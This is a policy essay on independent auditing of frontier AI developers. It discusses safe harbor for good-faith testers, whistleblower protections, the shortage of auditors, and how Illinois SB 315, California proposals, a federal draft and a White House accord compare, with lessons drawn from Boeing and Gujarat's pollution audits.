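In March 2024, hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue or suspend people who test their systems in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Because criminals could claim to be researchers, Brundage and colleagues would protect only testers who follow set rules, such as not misusing sensitive information, and would let a court or other body check afterwards whether they had followed them. Companies could adopt most of these protections without waiting for a law.

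Professional auditors also need some legal protection, because a developer could sue them if a critical report lowered its share price. But complete protection would shield careless auditors too. Brundage and colleagues want any protection to depend on good practice and to leave no gap where neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm.

Employees who talk to evaluators need different rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting process and give employees monthly updates on their reports. Wilson Sonsini notes that staff in California can sue over retaliation. California's protections cover reports to the authorities and to people with responsibility inside the company, but not conversations with outside evaluators.

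A law could protect employees who honestly answer questions from an official evaluator bound to secrecy. The dispute over OpenAI's three dismissals shows why such protection matters. Companies would object that staff could reveal more than the evaluator needs, but the law could still let employers discipline anyone who passes secrets to other people.

### Enough trained people

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. If each of 12 developers needed a team of 15, the teams would take 180 of these people, leaving few to design new tests or check the auditors' work.

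A law that demands audits too soon could produce many bad ones. Aviation shows the risk of an overseer relying on a company's own experts. By the time of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people, the American regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who represented the regulator said they felt undue pressure from management.

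Brundage and colleagues recommend formal qualifications for auditors and extra training for academics, who could work on audits part time. They point out that product-testing laboratories multiplied once there was enough demand for them. Announcing an audit requirement a few years before it takes effect gives people a reason to train, as long as the government doesn't lower the standard when the deadline arrives.

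### How present rules compare

In summer 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028 under Senate Bill 315, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York only ask developers to describe how they use outside assessors, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains.

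Other proposals cover different parts of the problem:

| Rule | Form | What it adds | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | State law | A yearly audit, with access to unredacted material | Choosing and paying the auditor |
| California SB 813, early version | State bill from 2025 | State-approved private bodies that certify developers | Whether to seek certification |
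| California AB 1405 | State bill from 2025 | A public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct | Whether to have an audit, unless another law requires one |
| Great American AI Act | Federal draft from June 2026 | Federal licences for auditors | Hiring an auditor from those with a licence |
| White House Accord | Voluntary agreement from September 2026 | Promises of internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Whether to keep the promises |

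The Illinois law is strongest on access. Wilson Sonsini reports that developers must give auditors everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published material. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the bill barred auditors from having any financial interest in the developer beyond their fee, which could not depend on the audit's result.

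But developers will choose and pay their own auditors, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. Even with a fixed fee, auditors will still hope to be hired again next year. Illinois could fix this without rewriting the whole law by collecting the fees itself and assigning auditors from an approved list.

The audit's scope is also a weakness. It tests whether a developer has complied with the law, which largely means following a safety framework the developer wrote itself, so a company that promised little could pass easily. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors compare companies with the industry's best practice.

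The public will see only a "high-level summary", which the developer must publish within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. DLA Piper (2026) adds that developers must keep the unredacted reports for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards. After an accident, investigators could at least ask to see the auditor's findings.

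According to DLA Piper, the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license and oversee the auditors that developers hire. Licensing could remove incompetent auditors, but Gujarat also licensed its environmental auditors, and those paid by the plants they audited still underreported pollution. The early version of SB 813 would also have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, so a lenient certifier could have protected a careless company from being sued by people the company had harmed.

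The accord has the widest reach of these rules, since Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all signed it. The Associated Press reported that President Trump would name someone to oversee it. But the accord has no legal force, and Trump described it as "morally binding". It could still help if the companies used it to agree on common terms for auditors.

### What to give governments and what to keep outside them

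Only governments can collect a compulsory levy, stop a dangerous release or force a developer to admit an auditor. They should also license auditors, protect employees and investigate serious incidents. The investigators should work separately from the regulator, because the regulator's mistakes may have contributed to the incident. Congress separated the air-crash investigators from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s for this reason. Some tests for biological, nuclear and cyber dangers also require secret information that governments shouldn't share widely.

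But governments have their own interests. They buy AI, want companies to invest, and fear falling behind other countries. They can also be secretive. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before a release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The administration kept its framework for these reviews confidential. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. Without the framework, outsiders can't judge whether the reviews are meaningful.

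Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It would be a nonprofit with power to withdraw auditors' licences, and a government would approve its standards. To prevent capture, several governments could appoint its board, which would include many people from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Such a board would be harder for one government or company to control, but slower to agree on new standards in a field that changes within months.

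Independent nonprofits would still have work that neither companies nor governments can be trusted to do alone. They can repeat a sample of official tests, as in Gujarat, where the engineers who repeated the readings came from colleges rather than from the plants or the regulator. They can also compare developers publicly, invent tests for dangers that the rules don't yet cover, argue that nobody should build a particular system, or sue a government that fails to enforce its own law.

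To oversee AI independently, nonprofits would need a legal right to see some audit files and enough funding from sources that neither a developer nor a minister can cut off. The files might embarrass the governments that have to release them, so legislators should put the right of access into law before the first damaging report.
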